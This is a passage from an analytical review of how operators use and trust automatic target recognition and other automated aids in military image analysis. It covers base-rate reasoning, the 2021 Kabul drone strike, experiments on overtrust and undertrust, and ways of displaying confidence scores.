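Du and her colleagues tested whether people do better with some reliability figures than with others. Sixty university students controlled a simulated swarm of drones while watching for threats in its photographs. In each ten-second trial, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair. They also received four new images, one of which might show a threat, defined as a person. An automatic detector played the word "Danger" when it detected a threat. Students could see either the tracking display or the images, and each switch took half a second. They could report a threat as soon as the alert sounded, or check the images first and lose time on tracking.

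Threats appeared in 30% of trials. Each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector (d′ = 1.5) and 50 with a more reliable one (d′ = 3). One group learned the detector's predictive values, another its overall share of correct responses, and a third its hit and correct-rejection rates. Every student practiced calculating their group's figures until they got them right, and the figures stayed on the screen during the trials.

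They measured compliance as the share of alerts that students reported without checking, and reliance as the share of silent trials in which students neither checked nor reported a threat. The results for the less reliable detector were:

| Information given | Values shown | Reliance | Compliance | Detection accuracy | Total score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% for alerts, 92% for silence | 84% | 18% | 86% | 11.0 |
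| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 32% | 84% | 10.6 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 33% | 85% | 9.9 |

Reliance was significantly higher when students saw predictive values than when they saw overall accuracy or hit and correct-rejection rates. With the more reliable detector, reliance was 91%, 80% and 60% respectively, and only the difference between 91% and 60% was significant. The kind of information made no significant difference to compliance, trust or detection accuracy. Students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates had lower total scores because they checked silent trials more often and so did worse at tracking.

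Du and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid showing hit and correct-rejection rates directly. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the students neglected the base rate, because the researchers never told them what it was, and nobody can work out the predictive values without it. When the less reliable detector gave no alarm, it would be right 99.8% of the time if 1% of trials contained a threat, 92% at the actual 30%, and 84% at 50%. Students received feedback after each trial, so they could gradually estimate the base rate, but the third group started without it, while the first group didn't need it.

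The reliance figures also fit a simpler explanation, that students relied more on the detector when the number on the screen was higher. The percentages that students could have taken as the chance that silence was right were 92%, 74% and 69% for the less reliable detector, and 97%, 90% and 89% for the more reliable one. Reliance fell in the same order as these percentages for both detectors. If this explanation is right, some of the third group may have read the 69% correct-rejection rate as the chance that silence meant safety, again confusing the two percentages.

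The paper's standard for good behavior is also questionable. It treats the predictive values as the optimal rates of compliance and reliance, so that if silence is right 92% of the time, a student should rely on it in 92% of silent trials. Psychologists call setting response rates this way probability matching. For the airport, the paper concludes that the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 alarms, but the officer doesn't know which 16 are real. If all alarms look the same, checking 16 at random would find two or three of the 16 threats. The officer should instead check all the alarms or none, depending on how the burden of checking compares with the harm of missing a threat.

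Under the experiment's scoring rules, a correct detection earned up to 5 points, minus half a point for each second it took. Making no report when there was no threat earned 5 points, and any wrong answer earned nothing. Suppose a student needs one second to report an alert without checking and three seconds to check first. With the less reliable detector, 13 of 24 alerts were real, so reporting without checking earns an average of 2.4 points per alert, and checking first earns 4.2. When the detector is silent, checking adds only 0.3 points, because only two of the 26 silent trials contained a threat. If each check loses the student between 0.3 and 1.8 tracking points, the best policy is to check every alert and no silent trials, which means 0% compliance and 100% reliance.

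By this standard, the group with predictive values came closest to the best policy on both measures, complying less than the others (18% against about 32%) and relying more. The difference in compliance wasn't significant, but with only 60 students, that doesn't rule out a real effect. Du and colleagues regard the low compliance as too much checking and partly blame a boring tracking task, but checking alerts that were wrong almost half the time may have been sensible.

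The task differs from ATR validation. Students who checked the images looked for a person in photographs that contained no decoys, whereas an analyst may study a radar image for some time and still be unsure. The students also received one figure for the whole detector, not a score for each object. Finally, 30% is a high base rate. The researchers expect predictive values to help more where threats are rare, since the detector would then raise no alarm most of the time, but they didn't test this.

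### Does the score already include the base rate?

An operator who has learned to allow for base rates also needs to know whether the ATR software has already done so. As explained earlier, a score of 0.90 calibrated on equal numbers of targets and non-targets corresponds to a probability of 0.16 where only 2% of objects are targets. If the software has already made this correction, it displays 0.16, and the operator shouldn't correct it again. Multiplying the corrected odds of 9 to 49 by 1/49 a second time would give 9 to 2,401, or a probability of about 0.004.

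| | Operator takes the score as it stands | Operator applies the 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.90 leaves out the base rate | 0.90 (too high) | 0.16 (right) |
| Score of 0.16 includes the base rate | 0.16 (right) | 0.004 (too low) |

Both mistakes can change the decision. A probability of 16% is well above the earlier threshold of 4.8% for a second look at a possible launcher, but an operator who applied the base rate twice would dismiss the object. An operator who neglected the base rate would be almost certain the object was a launcher, and might see no need for a second look.

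The second correction can also come from someone else. If an analyst lowers 0.90 to 0.16 and reports "about one in six", a commander who knows that launchers are rare in the area may lower the figure again. The analyst can prevent this by saying that the figure already accounts for this rarity.

An operator who knows that the score leaves out the base rate still has to decide which base rate to use, because the share of targets changes as an ATR system filters out objects. SAIP's second filter, for example, cut the false objects from 905 to 30 and kept most of the vehicles. If the area contained ten target vehicles, targets would make up about 1% of the objects before this filter and 23% after it. Combining the final matching score with the 1% would leave out the second filter's evidence, but using the 23% would count that evidence twice if the score already included it. As Koehler points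 out, real situations rarely come with one obvious base rate.

Engineers can check whether scores include a suitable prior by adding them up. If the scores are calibrated posteriors, their sum over all objects is the expected number of targets. If the launcher scores of 5,000 objects add up to 700, but reliable intelligence puts the number of launchers at about 100, the scores probably leave out the local base rate or include one from somewhere else. An operator who sees only the flagged objects can't make this check, because the sum must also include the scores of unflagged objects.

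### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The published record of the strike describes in some detail how people reasoned from a vehicle type to a target.

General Kenneth McKenzie said at a briefing that his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). One recurring detail was that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Corolla. On the morning of the strike, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans associated with the group, and drones followed the car for eight hours.

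The Corolla was also the most common car in Kabul. Al Arabiya's *The trusty Japanese car of the Afghan people* (2013) counted 194 Corollas and 89 other vehicles during a ten-minute drive through the city. It also cites an estimate by the head of the traffic police that Corollas made up 80% of Kabul's 700,000 vehicles. A used-car dealer quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Afghanistan gives antiquated Toyotas a new life* put the share at about 90% nationwide. None of these figures comes from a careful survey, but they all indicate that Corollas were an ordinary sight. White was a popular color because it hid the dust.

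Suppose 80% of vehicles were Corollas and one Corolla in five was white. Kabul would then have had about 112,000 white Corollas, and about one innocent driver in six would have had one. If ten innocent people drove to the compound that day, the chance that at least one came in a white Corolla was 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. So the intelligence could have been right that an attacker would use a white Corolla and still have given little reason to suspect this one.

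The stop at the compound was more specific evidence, and McKenzie said his forces chose the car because of it. He said the compound was definitely associated with the Islamic State, and rockets did come from nearby the next day. But *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that *The New York Times* found that the building was the home of Ahmadi's boss, and that Ahmadi had stopped there to pick up a laptop. The newspaper also identified the car that launched the rockets as a white Toyota.

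Khan obtained 66 pages of Central Command's investigation, which describe what happened after the stop. Analysts concluded that a package contained explosives because of its size and because people handled it carefully. They took a winding route as a sign that the driver was avoiding surveillance. Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work and taking containers of water home to his family. Such behavior is evidence of an attack only if attackers show it more often than other people do. The later observations also weren't independent, because analysts interpreted each one in light of their existing suspicion. Someone who treated them as separate confirmations would become increasingly certain from very little new evidence.

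The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page public summary, attributes the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". It does not describe the mistake as base-rate neglect. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for or interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. According to the summary, the mistaken assessment was based mainly on interpreting intelligence and the car's movements. The investigation found no violation of law, and the summary stresses how serious the threat was at the time.

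The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, thought the intelligence had probably been sound and the error lay in connecting it to a particular house and car, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes him on the vehicle his forces should have followed: "We actually never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla". His explanation is compatible with base-rate neglect, since people are more likely to match a description to the wrong car when many cars fit it. But that is an interpretation, and the public documents don't record whether anyone considered how common the model was.

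The summary doesn't mention an ATR system, and no public finding attributes the strike to an ATR error. The full Air Force report is classified, and the findings of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's separate review, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), are not public either. The case is therefore evidence about human judgment, not software. The car's type was never in doubt, so an ATR system that correctly labeled it "Toyota Corolla" with a confidence of 0.99 would not have helped determine whether it was a threat.

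### What studies of trained analysts leave open

There is very little direct evidence on how trained image analysts use base rates. Blunt and colleagues describe a pilot study in which an analyst judged the evidence on a real problem and combined those judgments mentally, while a computer combined them using Bayes' rule. The study compared these ways of combining evidence but didn't test whether analysts adjust for rare targets. Later experiments on automated aids have often used students.

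The Haifa experiment did use trained analysts and radar images, so its results can at least be compared with an ideal use of the base rate. To make as few errors as possible, an analyst should confirm a mark when the image favors a target by more than the prior odds against one. In the experiment, 80% of the vehicles marked with ellipses were targets, so the analyst should have confirmed a mark unless the image favored a non-target by more than 4 to 1. If only 2% of the marked vehicles were targets, the image would have to favor a target by more than 49 to 1. The analyst's sensitivity would be the same in both cases, but the criterion should be much stricter in the second.

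The Haifa analysts confirmed 84% of the marked targets and about 40% of the marked non-targets, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.25. Assuming normal curves of equal spread, analysts with that sensitivity would have made the fewest errors by confirming about 96% of the marked targets and 69% of the marked non-targets. The Haifa analysts were stricter and judged about 79% of the marked vehicles correctly, slightly less than the 80% they would have achieved by confirming every one.

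They may have given too little weight to the high base rate, or they may have considered a false target worse than a missed one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the share of true targets among the marked vehicles stayed at 80% and the ellipses carried no scores. To test directly whether analysts use base rates, researchers could show trained analysts the same images and scores in two sessions, one with targets in half the cases and one with targets in 2%. They would tell some analysts the base rate, let others learn it, and vary whether the scores already included it. Analysts who used the base rate correctly would become stricter when targets were rare if the scores left it out, but would make no further correction if the scores included it.

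## Do operators trust the system too much?

Operators overtrust a system when they accept its labels more often than the labels' accuracy warrants, and undertrust it when they reject labels they should have accepted. Researchers also call these misuse and disuse, and they use "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. These terms all describe operators' behavior, which can differ from the trust they report, usually on a questionnaire. An analyst may call a system excellent and still check every label, or call it useless and still confirm whatever it marks at the end of a long shift.

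### How much acceptance is warranted?

An operator can confirm a false label without trusting the system too much. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) describes an air traffic control task in which participants did better with an automated aid than without it when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. Any imperfect aid that people pay attention to tends to have both effects.

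Suppose an operator judges 85% of objects correctly alone, 95% when an aid gives the right advice and 60% when it gives the wrong advice (these figures are invented). If the aid is right 90% of the time, the operator's overall accuracy rises to 91.5%, so following it is justified even though it causes some errors. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 81%, and the operator would do better to ignore it. The operator breaks even when the aid is right about 71% of the time.

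How often an operator should accept the system's labels also depends on how much the operator can see in the image. The table gives the share of false labels an operator would confirm while making the fewest possible errors overall. It assumes normal curves of equal spread, as in the earlier calculations of d′, and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

| What the operator can tell from the image | 80% of labels right | 50% of labels right |
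|---|---|---|
| Very little (d′ = 0.5) | 99% | 40% |
| A moderate amount (d′ = 1.25) | 69% | 27% |
| A lot (d′ = 2.5) | 24% | 11% |

When the image is poor and the system is fairly accurate, the operator should confirm almost every label, because trying to reject the false ones would reject more true ones. Confirming almost every label when the image is clear would be overtrust. The best policy also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If confirming a false label is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, the right-hand column applies even when 80% of labels are right.

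To show overtrust, an experiment therefore has to establish both how accurate the system was and how well people did without it. Many experiments establish only one.

### Analysts who knew how reliable the marks were

The most relevant experiment is in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007), by Setter, Marciano and colleagues, from the University of Haifa group whose validation work appeared earlier. They tested 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force, who viewed the same kind of images as in that work and clicked on every vehicle they thought was a target. In three blocks of 12 images, red rectangles marked vehicles to imitate the output of an ATR system. Before each of these blocks, the researchers correctly told the analysts that 80%, 50% or 33% of the marked vehicles were targets. Each block had a counterpart that showed mirror images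 of the same scenes without rectangles.

| Share of marks that were targets | Hit rate with marks | Hit rate without | Change (points) | False-alarm rate with marks | False-alarm rate without | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.0% | 57.6% | +13 | 27.3% | 17.7% | +10 |
| 50% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 0 | 23.3% | 23.6% | 0 |
| 33% | 52.4% | 65.9% | −14 | 20.8% | 25.8% | −5 |

The analysts found more targets and clicked on more non-targets when the marks were reliable, and did less of both when the marks were unreliable. Setter and colleagues conclude that the marks changed the analysts' criterion but not their sensitivity. The hit and false-alarm rates support the conclusion about the criterion. A standard measure of the criterion is −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where a lower value means the observer says "target" more readily. This measure, calculated from the average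 rates, fell by about 0.34 in the 80% blocks, stayed the same in the 50% blocks and rose by about 0.26 in the 33% blocks.

The second half is less certain. In the 80% blocks, the published d′ values are 1.79 with marks and 1.58 without them, an improvement of 0.21, but the paper gives the difference as −0.21. The signs are reversed in the other two rows as well. Either the researchers subtracted the wrong way round or they swapped the column headings. If they swapped the headings, the marks made the analysts worse at telling targets from non-targets in both the 80% and the 33% blocks. The average rates imply changes in d′ of about +0.04, 0 and −0.19, which don't settle the matter for the 80% blocks but suggest that unreliable marks did some harm. The statistical test only compared the change in d′ across the three levels of reliability. It found no difference, but with 12 analysts, that is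 weak evidence that there was none.

The small sample affects the main result too. The analysts' hit rates with marks were almost the same in the 80% and 50% blocks (71% and 69%). Most of the contrast between those blocks comes from the unmarked images, where the hit rate was 58% in one set and 69% in the other. Subtracting the unmarked rates is the right way to adjust for this difference if the mirror images were equally difficult, but an unlucky result in one unmarked block would change the conclusion considerably. The effect on false alarms was also borderline, with a reported p-value just above the usual 5% cutoff.

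At face value, the result isn't evidence of overtrust. The analysts knew how many marks were right, and they became more willing to say "target" when the marks were good and less willing when they were bad, as Bayes' rule requires. It is harder to tell whether they adjusted by the right amount, because the published rates combine marked and unmarked vehicles. In the 33% blocks, the analysts found 13.5 fewer of every 100 targets and wrongly clicked on five fewer of every 100 non-targets. This reduces total errors only if non-targets outnumber targets by nearly three to one. With a more even mix, the analysts would have done better without the marks, and their mistake would have been being too suspicious.

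Setter and colleagues suggest that a score for each vehicle would work better than one figure for a whole block. If vehicles with high scores are more likely to be targets, analysts who relax their criterion only for those vehicles should get more hits without a matching rise in false alarms.

### Acceptance rises with the score

Spain's (2009) dissertation, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, tested how people respond to such scores. In the experiment, 115 participants looked for hidden enemy targets in simulated radar images. An imperfect aid advised them and gave its confidence as 75%, 50% or 25%, while one condition had no aid. The aid had the characteristics of an expert for some participants and of a novice for others.

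Confidence and expertise both influenced how much participants trusted and complied with the aid, particularly when the images were poor. So people do use scores, as Setter and colleagues hoped. But participants also raised more false alarms as the aid's confidence increased, and more with the expert aid. In a related experiment with 41 participants, Spain and Bliss also found that false alarms increased with the aid's confidence. Their participants complied more readily with a highly confident expert than with a highly confident novice.

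More false alarms at higher scores don't prove overtrust, since anyone who says "target" more readily will raise more false alarms. Spain's finding about low scores is more worrying. He concludes that participants trusted the aid inappropriately when its confidence was low because they judged the ratings by analogy and did not reason out what they implied. Judging by analogy here means treating the aid like a familiar kind of adviser, such as an expert with a hunch.

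Operators can misread a score of 25%. In a yes-or-no task, if "target, 25%" means that such advice is right one time in four, there is a 75% chance that no target is present. An operator who takes it as weak support for a target is leaning toward the less likely answer. If the system chooses among ten vehicle types, however, 25% may be the score of the most probable type, which is useful to know.

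### More confidence without more accuracy

Marks can also change how sure operators feel. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 observers at an American air force base looked for a Scud missile launcher in radar images. None had operational experience with radar, although nine had taken part in earlier laboratory studies with such images. Every image contained the launcher, a truck chosen because it resembled the launcher, and a communications van. The observers clicked on the object they thought was the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They saw each of 180 images twice, once with four white boxes marking the detector's strongest responses and once without boxes.

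The observers found the launcher in 79% of images either way, and they were no faster with the boxes. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 4.1 to 4.4. The boxes covered the launcher in two thirds of the images, and the researchers went on to divide the results by what the boxes had marked:

| Boxes | Correct, all sites | Confidence, all sites | Correct, scattered trees | Confidence, scattered trees |
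|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 4.1 | 63% | 3.1 |
| No vehicle marked | 71% | 3.9 | 51% | 2.5 |
| Launcher and truck marked | 80% | 4.7 | 53% | 4.3 |
| All three vehicles marked | 88% | 4.7 | 82% | 4.6 |

The third row shows the greatest mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Among scattered trees, the hardest of the three sites, observers who saw boxes on the launcher and the truck were much more confident than those without boxes, but they were right only 53% of the time, ten points less. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two marked vehicles. The boxes may have convinced observers that they had found the vehicles without helping them tell the launcher from the truck.

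See and colleagues warn that an unreliable aid can be worse than none, citing the drop to 71% when every box was false. But each kind of marking appeared on its own set of images, while the "no boxes" figure averages over all of them. At the open site, observers found the launcher in 100% of the images where the boxes marked no vehicle, compared with 95% without boxes. False boxes can hardly have helped them, so those images were probably easier than average. Some of the bad results among the trees may likewise come from harder images. Comparing each image with an unmarked version of itself would have separated the effect of the boxes from the difficulty of the images.

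The researchers count the added confidence as a benefit because operators must decide under difficult conditions. That is reasonable for a pilot who might otherwise hesitate over a correct answer, but the added confidence is a drawback when someone else relies on the operator's report. A commander may treat an analyst's confidence as evidence in addition to the system's label, although that confidence came partly from the label.

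### Following random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the most dramatic evidence of overtrust. Participants in its experiments played a drone operator deciding whether to fire a missile. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight gray aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

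A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants at random. It introduced itself as fallible and told them that the decision was theirs, but they didn't know that its advice was random. After hearing the advice, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The first experiment had 135 participants at a university, and the second had 423 online.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
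|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's advice was random, so it gave participants no reason to reverse their answers. They reversed many anyway, which means they trusted it too much. Politeness alone doesn't explain this, because participants who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to follow it. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. A human appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 68% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65% when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

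Participants could hardly have discovered that the advice was worthless, though, because they never learned whether an answer was right. Suppose a participant who is right 72% of the time works with a good adviser who is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The two would agree in about 63% of trials, or seven or eight out of 12. The random robot agreed with participants in about six. Twelve trials are too few to tell these advisers apart. Participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was highly capable. If it had been, many of their reversals would have been sensible.

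The effect on confidence resembles that in the launcher study. When the robot happened to agree, participants who kept their answers became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. Participants who reversed their answers after the robot disagreed had been less confident to begin with (about 49% in the first experiment, compared with 66% for those who kept their answers).

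Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble military procedures for identifying targets. The most important difference is that participants couldn't check the robot's answer against the aerial image, which looked the same whichever symbol it had carried. They had to choose between their fading memory of the symbol and the robot's answer. An analyst validating a label can study the vehicle again, measure it or ask for another image. The experiment therefore shows what may happen when a validation display offers no usable evidence besides the system's answer, and is weaker evidence about displays that offer more.

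People may also accept a machine's answers on questions of fact while rejecting its advice on what to do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, participants considered a military dilemma with advice from a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot questioned whether a computer could understand morality. One called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. None said they had followed it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But these are self-reports, and people can be influenced by advice without knowing it. An ATR label also looks like "intel", so an operator who would never let a computer decide whether to attack may still accept its identification of a vehicle as a launcher, which may largely determine whether they attack.

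### False alarms and undertrust

Designers of detection systems usually worry that operators will trust the system too little. If many alarms are false, operators may start to ignore them all, including the true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. A review by See and colleagues describes older experiments that suggest this effect. In a 1986 study of radar images, operators found 67% of targets without help, 90% with software that made one false detection per image, and 67% with software that made three. In a 1980 study, participants were distracted when there were more than four false alarms, but they were also uneasy when there were too few.

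Two experiments on detecting underwater mines complicate this account. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 students look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An ATR system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. At its low setting, it flagged 39 of 50 mines and 6 of 50 empty images. At its high setting, it flagged 45 mines and 12 empty images. It was correct 83% of the time at either setting, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2. The researchers told half the students which setting was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect.

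Doubling the false-alarm rate did not lower the students' stated trust. Being informed raised it slightly, although informed students were no better at finding mines. Uninformed students said "mine" more readily when the system was set to flag more, while the informed students' criterion stayed about the same. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed students showed automation bias, since the share of images with mines hadn't changed. However, some shift of this kind is normal, because a person who gives the system's advice a fixed, sensible weight will also report more mines when the system flags more.

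After some practice, the students were right 84% of the time without the system and 81% to 82% of the time with it, slightly less often than either they or the system alone. The system was right about five times for each time it was wrong, so a student should have followed its advice unless the evidence in the image was more than 5 to 1 against it. If the student's errors and the system's were unrelated, that policy would have produced about 90% correct answers. The achievable figure was probably lower, because an unclear image is difficult for both. Since the system's advice didn't improve their accuracy, the students must have followed some bad advice and rejected some good advice. Their main problem was telling which advice to follow, rather than trusting the system too much or too little.

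The experiment is also a weak test of the cry-wolf effect. Because half the images contained mines, 79% of the flags were right even at the high setting. If only 1% of images had contained mines, fewer than 4% of those flags would have been right, and the students might have reacted very differently.

In a second mine-detection experiment, from 2023, 50 psychology students received advice from an automated aid and from a supposed human "co-commander", whose answers also came from the computer. The aid was wrong in about 31% of trials. For one group most of its errors were false alarms, and for the other most were misses. Trust in the aid declined during the session in both groups, and the kind of error made no significant difference. But the students whose aid mostly missed mines trusted the co-commander more than the other group did, and only they became more confident in themselves. They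 may have noticed mines that the aid had missed and credited themselves and the co-commander.

In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both. When two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them always agrees with the user's first impression, which may make the user feel safe sticking with it.

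Feedback may explain why false alarms lower trust in some experiments and not in others, since people can only lose trust over false alarms they recognize. Neither group of mine hunters learned during the main task which flags were false. In a 1991 study that See and colleagues describe, observers rated the tactical value of an ATR system and could then compare its marks with the targets' true positions. Their ratings fell as the number of false alarms rose. Operators may therefore keep trusting a poor system if they rarely find out what the flagged objects were, or lose trust in a good one after seeing an obvious mistake.

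### Expertise, time, workload and image quality

Training in reading images ought to protect against overtrust, because it gives an operator more evidence to weigh against a label. None of the experiments described here tested this by giving trained analysts and novices the same images and the same aid. The Israeli analysts responded sensibly to the stated reliability, but an aid can also mislead professionals. In an experiment with 115 airport security screeners, an explosives detector sometimes marked the wrong part of an X-ray image that contained a gun or a knife. The screeners missed more knives in those images than when the detector marked nothing. An ATR mark might likewise draw an analyst's attention away from a launcher elsewhere in the scene.

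Knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise, and its effect on trust is nonlinear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and describing the aid as highly tested also mattered. The participants were from the general public, so the results can't be applied directly to analysts, but they suggest that a short introduction to an ATR system could increase overtrust if it leaves out how the system fails.

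People who work with a flawed system may even learn its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from a system that consistently mislabeled one kind. In one of the three experiments, they kept making many of the same mistakes after the help stopped, and they extended the bias to ambiguous images the system had not been wrong about. A second analyst who has worked with the same ATR system for months may therefore not be an independent check, even with the labels hidden, because they may have learned to make the same errors.

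The evidence on time pressure is old and mixed. See and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which people had two, four, six or eight seconds to name a ship in an infrared image, with an aid that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The time limit did not affect accuracy. Only the 70% and 90% aids improved on unaided performance, and the 90% aid saved 0.3 seconds. In a 1997 experiment, a system that showed its closest match and a confidence rating made people more accurate but about 25% slower, probably because they spent time looking up the extra information. A display that helps analysts judge labels may therefore not help someone much if they have two minutes for a whole image.

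Heavy workload doesn't always produce overtrust either. The students in Du's drone experiment still checked most of the alerts while doing a second task. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), a US Army study, tested 22 drone operators on a simulated target identification system that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The researchers expected a clear difference in trust but found none overall. The most tired operators, however, trusted the accurate system more, and the inaccurate one less, than their rested colleagues did. With so few operators divided between two systems and three levels of fatigue, chance could easily have produced this pattern.

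The results agree best on image quality. Spain's participants were more influenced by the aid when images were poor. In a ship-identification study from 1991, an accurate aid helped most when the images were badly distorted, and in the launcher study correct marks helped most among trees. The table at the start of this section shows that operators should rely more on the system when the image is bad, as long as the system is as accurate on bad images as on good ones, but it often isn't. An unusual viewing angle or unfamiliar ground can make the system's score wrong on the same images that are hard for the analyst to read, so the score can be least reliable where the analyst has the most reason to use it.

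## Which ways of showing uncertainty help?

An ATR display can show uncertainty by adding a number, a shape, a filled bar or a word such as "warning" to each label. Any of these may change how well operators tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity), how readily they say "target" (criterion), how long they take, or how much they say they trust the system. Operators may like a display and respond to it without making fewer mistakes.

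*Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images*, an undated study by the University of Haifa group, compared three formats. Twelve expert analysts viewed radar images with marks around the objects that the ATR system designated as targets. In some images, the shape of the mark showed whether the system's confidence was below 0.70, about 0.80 or above 0.90. In others, a number gave the same information, and in the rest, every mark was a plain ellipse that showed no confidence level. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ hardly differed between the formats. If anything, analysts did slightly better with the plain ellipses, with a borderline reduction in false alarms.

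Yet the analysts seem to have used the scores. When the researchers pooled the shapes and numbers and grouped the marked objects by confidence, hit rates and false-alarm rates both fell as confidence fell. Low-scoring objects may also have looked less like targets, which would produce the same pattern. Marking the same objects with plain ellipses would show how much of the drop came from the scores.

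### Using a score and gaining little from it

Analysts who follow the scores accept more marks, both true and false, when confidence is high, and fewer when it is low. Over a whole set of images, these shifts largely cancel out. A calibrated score should still give some overall gain, but it can be very small.

Suppose an analyst reviews 300 marks, 100 at each of three confidence levels, and 65%, 80% and 95% of the marks at those levels are targets. The analyst has a d′ of 1.25, about the same as in the Haifa validation experiment. The table compares the fewest mistakes the analyst could make knowing only the average (80%) with the fewest they could make knowing each mark's score. It also shows this comparison for an area with fewer targets, where the shares are 5%, 10% and 45%.

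| Targets among 300 marks | Scores shown | Targets confirmed | Non-targets confirmed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | No | 230 | 41 | 51 |
| 240 | Yes | 228 | 34 | 46 |
| 60 | No | 19 | 10 | 51 |
| 60 | Yes | 32 | 13 | 41 |

With 240 targets, an analyst who uses the scores perfectly avoids only five mistakes in 300. Most marks are right even at the lowest level, so the best policy is to confirm most of them, with or without scores. Twelve analysts who adjusted imperfectly could easily have shown no gain.

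The Haifa study argues that there is good reason to expect confidence scores to help in "real life", even though they did not help in the experiment. The lower half of the table shows one reason. When most marks are false, an analyst without scores has to be strict with all of them and confirms only 19 of the 60 targets. With scores, the analyst can be less strict with high-scoring marks and confirms 32. Scores could also help an analyst who is short of time decide what to examine first.

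But the calculation assumes accurate scores, and calibration often fails in new terrain or with unfamiliar vehicles. In real work, a score could help operators more, but it may also be less accurate. The claim is plausible, but researchers would need to test it by repeating the comparison with rare targets and with scores that are sometimes wrong.

### Where to put the number

Research on combat identification, the task of telling friends from enemies, has found clearer effects on the criterion. Some of the aids soldiers use send an electronic query that a friendly transponder answers. If no answer comes, the aid reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated version of this task and told half of them how reliable the aid was. Those participants adjusted their criterion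 to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others did. The Israeli radar analysts made a similar adjustment when they knew what share of marks were targets.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson followed this up in 2011 with displays that showed reliability continuously. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh pattern, and showed the reliability information either with the target's identity or apart from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identity were shown together. They also told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in one of the two experiments they did so only when reliability was low.

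Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration*, questioned four crew members of the American Joint STARS radar aircraft who had tried an ATR system built to find mobile missile launchers. The system drew colored boxes on the radar image and added labels such as "TEL UP", meaning a launcher with its missile raised. Three of the four also wanted a confidence rating. One suggested "TEL Up %80", and another thought a simple figure would be necessary for targeting decisions.

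The system already offered the probability in an optional window. On a five-point scale, the operators gave this window the lowest average rating of any ATR feature for awareness of the situation (4.0, against 4.75 for the boxes). The three who rated its effect on workload gave it an average of 2.3, where 3 meant no change and lower numbers meant more work. They may have disliked opening another window, not the number itself, since three of the four also wanted the whole ATR display built into their normal screen. That would agree with the experiment by Neyedli and her colleagues. The survey is evidence that operators want the figure, but it covers only four people, two of whom marked some of their answers as based on laboratory demonstrations, and Riegler and colleagues did not measure whether a confidence figure made anyone more accurate.

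### Confidence that changes during the task

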